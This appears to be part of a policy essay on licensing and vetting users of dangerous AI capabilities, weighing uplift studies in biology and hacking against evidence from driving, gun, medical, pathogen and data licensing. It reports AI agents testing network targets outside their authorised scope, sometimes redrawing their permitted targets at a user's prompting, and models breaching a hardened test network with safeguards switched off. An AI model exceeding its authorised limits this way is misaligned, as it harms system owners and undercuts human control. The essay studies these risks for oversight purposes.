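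An employer can see things that an AI company can't, such as a scientist working at odd hours on experiments nobody assigned. OpenAI requires a named person to watch for insider threats, which makes it more likely that someone will act on such signs. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as suspicious downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. They add that providers don't yet have good records of normal activity, so the software would raise many false alarms.

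Institutional accountability can also discourage reporting. A university that could lose access for all its staff has a reason to deal with an incident quietly. OpenAI's 24-hour rule makes failing to report a breach of contract, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it learns of the incident. Suppliers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than promptly reported misuse.

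Limiting what any approved user can obtain is a stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on identifying the insider. If a model won't answer the highest-risk questions for anyone, the scientist's credentials don't help him get the answers. A trusted research environment would also make it harder for him to take sensitive data or a dangerous model home. But honest scientists who study the worst pathogens lose the same help.

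He would still need to have his design made. If he ordered the DNA from a company that screens its customers, its staff could question him, though his employer's name would probably reassure them too.

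## Whether unskilled users are the dangerous ones

A competence test would prevent a lot of harm if AI turned unskilled people into capable attackers, or if unskilled people made dangerous mistakes that skilled people avoid. AI companies have worried mostly about the attackers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the models actually help novices. Finding out requires giving novices a model and seeing what they can do with it.

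### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people from the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working without human guidance.

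The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring how much the models could help than how often they would refuse.

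The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

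This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

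The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on hands-on work, but not against a modest one. It also can't show how much current models would help, because most participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

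*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and similarly concludes that AI helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. It also cites a dissenting analysis, according to which researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on knowledge and newer models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. The trial showed that accurate guidance doesn't guarantee a novice will succeed, but the dissent is a good reason to repeat the trial with newer models.

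### Novices against experts on a screen

The effect is easier to see on digital tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which they could work on for up to 13 hours. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and the rest had scientific or technical training and could program. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

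Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of the eight sets of problems. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four, including a test of practical virology, where novices scored 27.7% and experts 22.2%. The exception was a test of molecular biology, where novices scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

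The study shows that a model can make up for much of a novice's lack of knowledge on this kind of problem, but it has no group of experts with AI, so it can't tell us whether novices gain more from the model than experts do. This gap matters because a licence would give AI to those experts.

Chan and colleagues suspect that the largest gains go to people between complete novices and leading experts. People with basic university training can ask more precise questions and notice more of the model's errors than novices can, while specialists mainly gain speed. Well-resourced states may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more for them because they already have laboratories and trained staff. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not measurements. If they are right, a licensing exam would have trouble screening out the people in the middle, since a biology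 graduate who gained a great deal from the model might also pass.

Skill may also be becoming less important in these tests. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices using AI. Novices who deferred more to the model also tended to do better. One exception was a broad test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI beat even the best model alone.

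### A hacking model that needs only a goal

Recent models are better at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger defences than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

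The models received only an objective, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier tests. According to AISI, the best model in April had completed an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

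The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for public users.
- Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likens this to an attacker who already has a foothold.

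The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The test gives some idea of what people might do if they got the model without its safeguards, through approval, a jailbreak or theft. It therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to rob a bank.

AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but these runs seem to have needed no expertise from a user beyond setting up the software and choosing the target. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability also covers models that need little expertise from the user. A model can meet it by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

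Human experts aren't redundant yet. When the testing company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for new flaws in real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). A very skilled attacker might therefore use the model to do things that neither could do alone. With weaker models, ordinary professional skill also makes a difference. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attacked a test network by itself and didn't get into any of the internal machines, but some of the people who used the same model on the same network did.

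### Counting malicious users

How much uplift matters depends on how many people get it and how many of them want to do harm. A simple model multiplies the three quantities:

$$\text{added harm}=N\times m\times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in a group, $m$ is the share who are malicious, and $u$ is their uplift, the increase in each malicious person's chance of carrying out an attack. The product is the expected number of extra attacks. In this model, all attacks are equally harmful, and the numbers below are invented.

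Suppose a million novices and ten thousand experts get access, and one person in 10,000 is malicious in both groups. There are then 100 malicious novices and one malicious expert. Suppose also that AI raises the expert's chance of success from 20% to 25%, an uplift of 5 percentage points. The experts' added harm is 0.05 attacks, and the novices' depends on their uplift:

| Novices' uplift (percentage points) | Extra attacks by novices | Extra attacks by experts | Greater danger |
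|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Experts |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Experts |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Novices |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | Novices |

The conclusion reverses when the novices' uplift reaches 0.05 points, a hundredth of the expert's, because there are a hundred times as many malicious novices. Experts' larger gains from AI therefore make them the greater danger only if those gains are far larger, or if experts do much more damage when they succeed. If one expert attack did as much harm as 50 novice attacks, novices would become the greater danger only above an uplift of 2.5 points. Such a difference in harm is a serious possibility in biology, since an expert could presumably choose a worse pathogen.

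The laboratory trial is too imprecise to settle the question. A rough calculation from Hong and colleagues' counts puts the effect of AI on completion anywhere between a fall of about 9 percentage points and a rise of about 6. That uncertainty is more than a hundred times larger than the 0.05 points at which the model's answer changes. Completing the trial's tasks is also much easier than carrying out an attack, so the uplift for an actual attack could be far smaller than a trial of this size could detect.

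For hacking, novices look more dangerous. Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds half the time, whoever gives it the goal. If there are 100 malicious novices and one malicious expert, the novices go from no chance of success to 50%, which adds an expected 50 successful attacks. The expert goes from 20% to 50%, which adds 0.3. Unskilled users then account for nearly all the added harm. The premise that the capability can do serious harm is also much easier to accept for hacking than for laboratory biology.

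### What a skill test measures when the model has the skill

This is a weaker argument for a skill test than it looks. In the hacking example, admitting only experts would prevent 50 of the 50.3 extra attacks, but mostly by admitting fewer people. A lottery that gave access to 10,000 of the novices and nobody else would do nearly as well, leaving on average one malicious user and half an extra attack. When the user's skill makes no difference to the result, the test works mainly by keeping 99% of people out.

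A skill test has two advantages over a lottery. Experts probably have more honest uses for a hacking model, so excluding non-experts would block fewer of those uses than excluding people at random. Studying for an exam would also put off some malicious novices, though perhaps not the most determined. But both advantages come from what the test suggests about a person's occupation and patience. A supplier can check more directly whether someone is a genuine security worker, without excluding those who do badly in exams.

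The alternative is to screen applicants for malice. A check that identified 90% of malicious applicants would cut the expected attacks in the example from 50.3 to about 5 and still admit nearly all of the 999,900 honest novices. Nobody has shown that a check this accurate exists, and a less accurate one would do worse than excluding novices. But a skill test would deny access to almost a million honest people.

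Skill tests could still be worthwhile for preventing accidents. Even when a model can break into a network, the user has to judge whether it should, so the test would have to cover safe practice and judgement as well as the ability to write an exploit.

### Mistakes by people who know their job

Yu and colleagues' study is the best available evidence on this question in hacking. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test and paired them mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use AI. Everyone spent eight hours attacking an identical network, with the same rules about which parts they could test.

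The people with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines, although someone without it got the highest individual score. The people with AI also tested forbidden parts of the network much more often. In some cases the model changed which targets it treated as permitted during the work, partly in response to what its user told it. Yu and colleagues conclude that having a person involved doesn't by itself keep a test within its authorised limits.

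This evidence counts against the idea that an ordinary penetration-testing exam would make AI use safe, since people with relevant experience overstepped more when they had AI. It counts less against the idea that competence helps, because the study compares people with and without AI rather than beginners and veterans using the same model. Veterans may well have overstepped less than beginners.

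Lawyers have made a similar mistake in public. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and in 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which came before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research using AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

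All these lawyers had passed professional exams, and any of them could have looked up the cited cases in minutes. They lacked the habit of checking, or perhaps didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case so convincingly. A law licence didn't show that they had that habit or knowledge. These incidents can't show how common the problem is among lawyers compared with lay people, because courts only notice the errors that reach them.

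### Lay people and medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) tested 1,298 lay people in Britain on descriptions of medical situations written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

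When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several a chatbot gave.

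These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. But the result shows that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically reach the user. A patient has to describe symptoms, understand the answer and act on it, and a lay person can go wrong at each step. In the AISI result, by contrast, a hacking agent collects its own information from the network and acts on it directly. This difference matters for licensing because the user's competence affects whether the task succeeds more when the model advises than when it acts.

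The trial doesn't support keeping lay people away from medical chatbots. People who used them did about as well as the control group, and the person at risk was usually the user. If anything, the trial supports designing chatbots that ask for the details people leave out.

### Training the user or improving the model

None of these studies compares a trained user with an improved model on the same task, so the evidence for one over the other is indirect. Improving the model has the better record on staying within limits. OpenAI's special training of GPT-6 Cyber nearly eliminated violations in the company's own test. Yu and colleagues' participants, who had experience but used an ordinary model, had the opposite result. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the evidence about users shows no improvement close to that size.

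There is little evidence on the effect of training users. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of instruction in using language models, so they couldn't measure its effect. People who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Better training might have changed that. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83.1% of the AI users tried to verify the model's answers, yet the models often did better on their own. This suggests that teaching novices to be sceptical isn't enough if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

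Software can also do some of the checking. A legal research tool could look up every citation in a database before showing it to the lawyer, which would catch an invented case even if the lawyer was careless. It wouldn't catch a real case that the model had described wrongly, so the lawyer would still have to read the cases. Improving the model seems to work best for errors that developers can define in advance, such as a forbidden address or a missing case. User competence matters more when the goal itself is the mistake, as when a hospital employee tells an agent to test fragile equipment.

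### The European Union's competence duties

European law already requires competence from some AI users, but it doesn't require an exam. Under Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. What is sufficient depends on people's knowledge and experience, and on where they use the system. The duty took effect in February 2025.

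Article 26 is stricter but covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. An organisation that uses one must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Requiring authority is sensible, because a recruiter who sees that the software is wrong can do little if only her manager may overrule it. Under the 2024 timetable, this duty was to apply from August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty on companies with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy.

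Both articles make the organisation responsible, so an employer can train a beginner, supervise her or give the work to someone else. This is more flexible than a personal licence, and it works well when the likely mistakes depend on the task. But the employer judges what is sufficient, and an employer that wants the work done cheaply may set a low standard. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty under either article, so someone asking a chatbot about chest pain at home needs no training.

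The Act also ties its competence duties to high-risk systems, which it defines largely by intended use rather than by the capabilities that worry AI companies most. Article 26 can therefore require a competent overseer for software that ranks job applicants, but it doesn't cover a model merely because the model can break into a network.

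## What licensing has achieved in other fields

European employers may judge for themselves whether their staff are competent to oversee AI, but drivers, gun buyers and doctors usually face an outside check. The results of those checks are the best available evidence on whether anyone can reliably tell who is competent, but they are hard to interpret. A licence tends to combine an exam with a background check, a delay, some supervised practice and the threat of losing the licence, and researchers mostly see what happens when a government adopts or drops all of these together. If harm falls after a government introduces licensing, the exam may not be the cause.

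The evidence on licensing comes from comparisons less direct than the best test, which would be to license some people who had failed the exam and count their accidents. Governments don't run that test.

### Driving

A driving test usually combines questions about the rules of the road with a drive beside an examiner. Because nearly everyone on the road has passed one, researchers have few untested legal drivers to compare them with and have mostly studied teaching instead.

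Driver education has had poor results. *School based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviewed three randomised trials and found no evidence that the lessons reduced crashes. The lessons did lead teenagers to get licences earlier, which puts more young drivers on the road. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 trials of courses for licensed drivers. Crashes were about 2% less common among those who took a course, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

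The driving test presumably still keeps some people who can't control a car off the road. But among people who can, a little more instruction seems to improve safety very little.

The hazard perception part of the British driving test has done better. Since 2002, candidates have had to watch film clips and respond as soon as they see a danger developing. Cohort II, a 2008 study of new drivers for the British government, found that people who had taken this test had about 11% fewer crashes of some types in their first year. It wasn't a randomised trial, but it is a hint that testing how early drivers notice danger may be more useful than testing how they handle the car.

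The evidence for graduated driver licensing is stronger. New drivers first drive only with an experienced adult, then alone with restrictions, typically on late-night driving and teenage passengers, and then get a full licence. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies that compared crash rates before and after such a scheme began, or between places with and without one. Crash rates fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5%, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies, and injury crashes fell by a median of 21%. Stricter schemes appeared to prevent more deaths.

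Those figures are crashes per 16-year-old, including the ones who don't drive, so a scheme could lower them just by delaying licences. Delay doesn't explain the whole fall, because crashes per licensed driver generally fell too. But delay can also do harm. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, found that strong American schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 12% more among 18-year-olds. Perhaps some teenagers waited until 18, when most states' restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice.

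Graduated licensing schemes mostly keep the same exam and change the rules before and after it, so a better exam can't explain the improvement. The Cochrane review doesn't establish which component matters most. The effect of the restrictions is also hard to separate from the fear of losing the licence, since a teenager who breaks the night-time rule may have to wait longer for full privileges. The restrictions apply to careful teenagers as well as reckless ones, and a careful teenager who works evenings may need a parent to drive her home.

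### Gun permits

Gun permits are closer to the AI problem in one respect, because most of the harm they target is deliberate. American federal law requires licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to run a background check, which normally takes minutes. Some states also have permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to apply to the police before buying from anyone. The police search local, state and federal records and often take fingerprints, and new buyers have to wait. A few states also require evidence of skill. In Connecticut, applicants must pass an approved course on handgun safety and use, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2020).

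*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared changes in homicide rates across 48 states from 1976 to 2022, between states that passed a new gun law and states that didn't. Laws requiring a permit for every gun were associated with 18.3% fewer firearm homicides, though the plausible range was 1.9% to 32%. Laws that only extended background checks to every sale made no detectable difference. Permit laws had no clear link with homicides committed by other means. This makes a general fall in violence a less likely explanation, because it would have reduced those homicides too.

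Other researchers have studied single states by comparing each with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states whose death rates tracked that state's before its law changed. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the law's effect. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 such studies and found the evidence for permits compelling. After Connecticut adopted its permit in 1995, firearm homicides were 40% lower than in its synthetic control and firearm suicides 15% lower. After Missouri repealed its permit in 2007, firearm suicides were 16% higher. A second method confirmed the fall in Connecticut's suicides but not the rise in Missouri's.

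*Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version of the method to hospital admissions for gunshot wounds. Admissions fell 32% in Maryland after it introduced a licence in 2013 and rose 36% in Missouri after the repeal. They changed little in Michigan, which dropped its licence for purchases from dealers but kept it for private sales. This would be expected if the licence mattered mainly where no other check existed.

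These effects are large, but the evidence comes from very few states. Maryland banned many assault weapons in the same law, and its admissions were already declining slowly. Siegel warns that states may adopt permits because their homicide rates are low or falling, which would make permits look more effective than they are.

This may be why reviewers disagree about the strength of the evidence. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls it strong. The research organisation RAND (2026) reviewed 207 studies at the end of a ten-year project and reported more confidence than before that permits may reduce homicides. But it still rates this as only "limited evidence", according to Napoletano's (2026) *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. RAND rates the evidence for waiting periods, which many permit systems include, as "moderate".

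Any effect that permits have probably doesn't come from the skill requirement. Missouri's permit never had one, and RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found only inconclusive evidence on safety training requirements. Siegel suggests that permits might work where background checks alone don't because applicants generally have to appear in person at a police agency, and because state databases pick up restraining orders and lesser violent offences that a federal search can miss. A permit also makes it harder to send a friend with a clean record to buy the gun. Doucette and colleagues cite a survey of people who knew Baltimore's underground gun market, in which 40% said guns had become harder to find after Maryland's law.

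There is much less evidence that licensing prevents rare catastrophes, the harm people most fear from biological AI. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* found that licensing, reference checks and waiting periods had no statistically distinguishable effect on how often such killings happened between 1974 and 2020. Napoletano reports that RAND found limited evidence that permits reduce mass shootings. Both results could be right, because when events are this rare, even an effective law may not produce a detectable change in the statistics.

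Handgun permits require lawful buyers to spend time, pay fees and give up some privacy. Permit laws are also vulnerable to repeal. Iowa repealed its permit requirement in 2021, and North Carolina did the same in 2023.

### Licences to work

More than a fifth of American workers need a licence for their job. Getting one typically requires training, an exam and a fee, and often a clean criminal record.

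Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages in an occupation by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. They estimated that it also reduced the occupation's total surplus, meaning the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what it costs them, by 12% on average. Customers seemed to think licensed work was better, but their greater willingness to pay offset only about 80% of the rise in prices.

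*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether stricter licensing improves quality, using data from a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Where state licensing rules were stricter, customers had fewer tradespeople to choose from and paid more, but they didn't give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

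These findings don't settle whether surgeons should be licensed, because states mostly disagree about licensing less dangerous work. Customers also don't notice every harm. A homeowner can rate a plumber's manners but probably not the safety of wiring inside a wall, and she has no reason to count a fire that spreads to the neighbours in her rating. Harm to strangers is the main reason for licensing AI users, and these studies hardly measure it.

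Medicine offers better evidence that an exam can predict harm. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for years after they took a Canadian licensing exam. In part of the exam, an assessor watched them examine actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations below their peers in communication later had about 38% more complaints that the regulator considered valid. All these doctors had earned their licences, so their scores provided useful information that a pass alone did not.

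This is about the closest example on record to the "moderately reliable procedure" that LaFollette asks for. It required an expensive exam with live assessors, followed by several years of complaints data to show that the scores were meaningful.

### Dangerous pathogens

American rules on dangerous pathogens are a much closer parallel to restrictions on AI capabilities, because they limit which scientists may work with material that could start an epidemic. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the rules to a 1996 law that required the health department to list the most dangerous organisms and toxins ("select agents"), control their transfer and set training requirements. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress also restricted who could have access to select agents. The FBI now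 screens everyone seeking access for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction.

The rules require institutions to register and, as the National Academies describe them, to see that people handling these agents are "properly trained". The government vets those people but doesn't set a national exam, so laboratories are responsible for making sure they are competent.

To see how the tighter rules affected research, Dias and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that isn't on the list. More papers appeared each year, more new authors joined the field, and work didn't become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions. But each paper cost far more. Anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards, according to figures that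 Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave to Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola the number fell from 14 to 6, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. The figures for *Klebsiella* didn't change.

The new rules can't account for all of that. Funding for biodefence rose steeply at the same time, and laboratories that suddenly receive a lot of money often have to build and hire before they publish. Research on *Klebsiella* presumably had no such increase in funding, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money.

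Still, scientists described burdens that came directly from the rules. They told Casman that paperwork doubled the time some projects took and that research money went to guards and cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that clearance to enter the highest-security rooms had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure laboratory. Part of that delay came from the Army's additional rules.

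Nobody knows how much security this vetting added, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. The FBI's main suspect in the anthrax attacks was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked on anthrax for many years and who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the most serious biological attack in recent American history came from someone who would have passed any test of skill. The attacks came before today's vetting, so there is no way to tell from this case whether it would have stopped him, but the case is a reason to be wary of expecting much from a competence test.

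Vickie Sutton, a biodefence policy expert quoted by Discover, argued that the laws slowed research without securing the stocks. Scientists have to keep an inventory of every sample, for example, but a thief could take a trace of bacteria from a tube, leave the tube in place and grow as much as he wanted. *Pathogen Security* recounts that the scientists Casadevall and Relman thought the rules could leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on countermeasures.

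List-based controls also fall behind the technology. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the programme covers a virus's genetic material only when it forms a whole genome, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences that a buyer can now order from a DNA company.

### Penetration testers and security researchers

In Britain, anyone may legally sell penetration tests, so accreditation is a certificate in the sense used earlier. CREST, an industry body, accredits firms and examines individuals, partly by having them break into practice machines within a time limit. The conditions are stricter for government systems, where the National Cyber Security Centre approves firms under a scheme called CHECK and testers need both a recognised qualification and security clearance.

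No published study seems to have examined whether accredited testers crash fewer systems or stray outside their instructions less often. Customers still find the certificates useful for choosing a supplier, and AI developers now use some of them in much the same way. The exams are also vulnerable to cheating. In 2020, leaked files appeared to contain material that one large firm's staff had used to prepare for CREST's exams, and CREST investigated.

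A live test has other protections that probably matter more than the exam. The client agrees the targets in writing, a senior tester supervises the junior ones, and a firm that takes down a client's website may not be hired again. Accredited firms have these protections too, so a good safety record wouldn't prove that certification was the cause.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authority, even to find and report a flaw. CyberUp, a campaign supported by security companies, wants a legal defence for researchers. Under its proposal, a court would consider whether the likely benefit outweighed the likely harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risk and acted in good faith, and whether they could show they were competent. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering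 a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

This would test competence only after someone was prosecuted, which is far cheaper than examining everybody and lets the court look at what the person did. Self-taught researchers could also point to their past work. But a researcher couldn't be sure in advance that she was protected, so a cautious one might still leave the flaw alone. The idea fits AI well when the possible harm is limited and repairable, but badly when a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

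### Researchers who use confidential data

Britain's statistics authority accredits researchers who want to work with confidential records about people and businesses. Applicants need a suitably quantitative degree or about three years' experience, and must take a course on handling the data safely and pass its test. Less experienced people can get provisional accreditation and work under the supervision of a fully accredited researcher. Accreditation lasts five years.

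Here access does depend on passing a skill test, and the skill isn't obvious. If a cell in a table of average incomes covers only two people, either of them can use the average to work out the other's income. An honest statistician who has never thought about this could easily publish such a table.

But the test is one of five controls. Under the Five Safes framework, the authority also asks whether the project is appropriate, removes identifying details from the data, makes researchers work in a secure setting that they can't download from, and has trained staff check every result before it leaves. An unlawful disclosure can bring up to two years in prison. If a researcher forgets everything she learned on the course, the output checker should still catch the two-person cell. This overlap makes the system safer, but it also makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to tell how much the course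 contributes. The main drawback is delay, since approval of a project can take months.

PhysioNet, a collection of medical data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relies heavily on training. Before downloading its best-known dataset, the anonymised records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, a researcher has to complete a short online course from the training company CITI, pass its quizzes, name a reference and sign an agreement. This takes an afternoon or so rather than months, and it has let people all over the world use the data.

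PhysioNet can't see what people do with the records after downloading them. In 2023 it had to tell users not to paste them into online services like ChatGPT, because sending the records to another company broke the agreement. Hardly anyone had a chatbot a year earlier, so people who passed the course then had probably never considered the question, and their certificates didn't show that they would avoid this mistake.

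### Which features carry over to AI

| Field | What the check covers | Measured effect | What probably causes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Knowledge, car control, noticing hazards | Graduated schemes: median 15.5% fewer crashes at 16 | Supervised practice, restrictions and delay | Lost mobility, perhaps more deaths at 18 |
| Gun permits | Police records, sometimes a safety course | 18.3% fewer firearm homicides in one large comparison | Vetting and delay | Time, fees and privacy |
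| Licensed trades | Training, exams, often a clean record | No better customer ratings | Unclear | Higher prices, 29% less employment |
| Medicine | Clinical skill under observation | Low communication scores predict more valid complaints | The exam predicts, but doesn't necessarily prevent | Expensive live exams |
| Dangerous pathogens | Personal history, with training left to the institution | Security gain unknown | Unknown | Each paper costs two to five times as much |
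| Penetration testing | Technical skill, plus clearance for government work | Apparently unmeasured | Unknown | Exam fees |
| Official data | Data-handling skill, experience, the project | Apparently unmeasured | Probably secure settings and output checks | Months of delay |
| Medical datasets | A short course, a reference and an agreement | Apparently unmeasured | Unknown | A few hours |

This record gives fairly weak support to the premise that a reliable test of competence exists. Some tests predict who will cause harm, and the two with the best evidence have candidates respond to a realistic situation instead of reciting rules. But the largest reductions in harm came from granting independence gradually and vetting, and no study in the table shows that adding a skill exam to an existing licence made strangers much safer.

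Gradual independence should also work well for AI, at least for hosted models, because a supplier can monitor every new user, which parents and police can't do with teenage drivers. The supplier can start users under the limits suggested earlier for beginners and relax those limits for people whose work has gone well. As with the 18-year-old drivers, some users will get full access with no practice if they can skip the restricted stage by waiting, or by joining an employer whose approval covers everyone.

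The lesson from gun permits applies only partly to AI. A police officer who meets an applicant and searches local records may learn things that a federal database misses, but an AI company with customers in a hundred countries has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is a university or an employer, which puts people who have neither at a disadvantage.

The assumption that the thing being licensed stays the same transfers worst to AI. Cars handle much as they did thirty years ago, so a licence from 1996 is still good evidence that its holder can drive. AISI's tests showed that hacking models changed far more than that between April and December 2026. Tamblyn and colleagues needed years of complaints to show that their exam predicted anything. An exam on a particular hacking model would be out of date long before anyone could validate it that way.

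A useful test would therefore have to focus on things that change slowly, such as checking who owns a system before attacking it, or noticing when an agent goes beyond its list of targets. Even then, a five-year certificate looks far too long. A short renewal after each major model release would be more sensible, though it would be a nuisance, especially for small firms.

AI suppliers have an advantage over everyone else in the table because they can record near misses, such as each time a safeguard stops an agent from leaving its permitted network, and can collect enough of them without waiting years. A supplier could give every new user a competence test, let those who passed and those who failed work under the same close supervision, and compare how often each group had to be stopped. If the rates were the same, the supplier could drop the test and keep the supervision.

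## Identity checks: how they work, how well, and what they cost in privacy

AI companies check identities mainly to trace misuse and make bans last. They have borrowed much of the know-your-customer (KYC) procedure from banks, which have dealt with the same problem for decades.

### A bank's check, step by step

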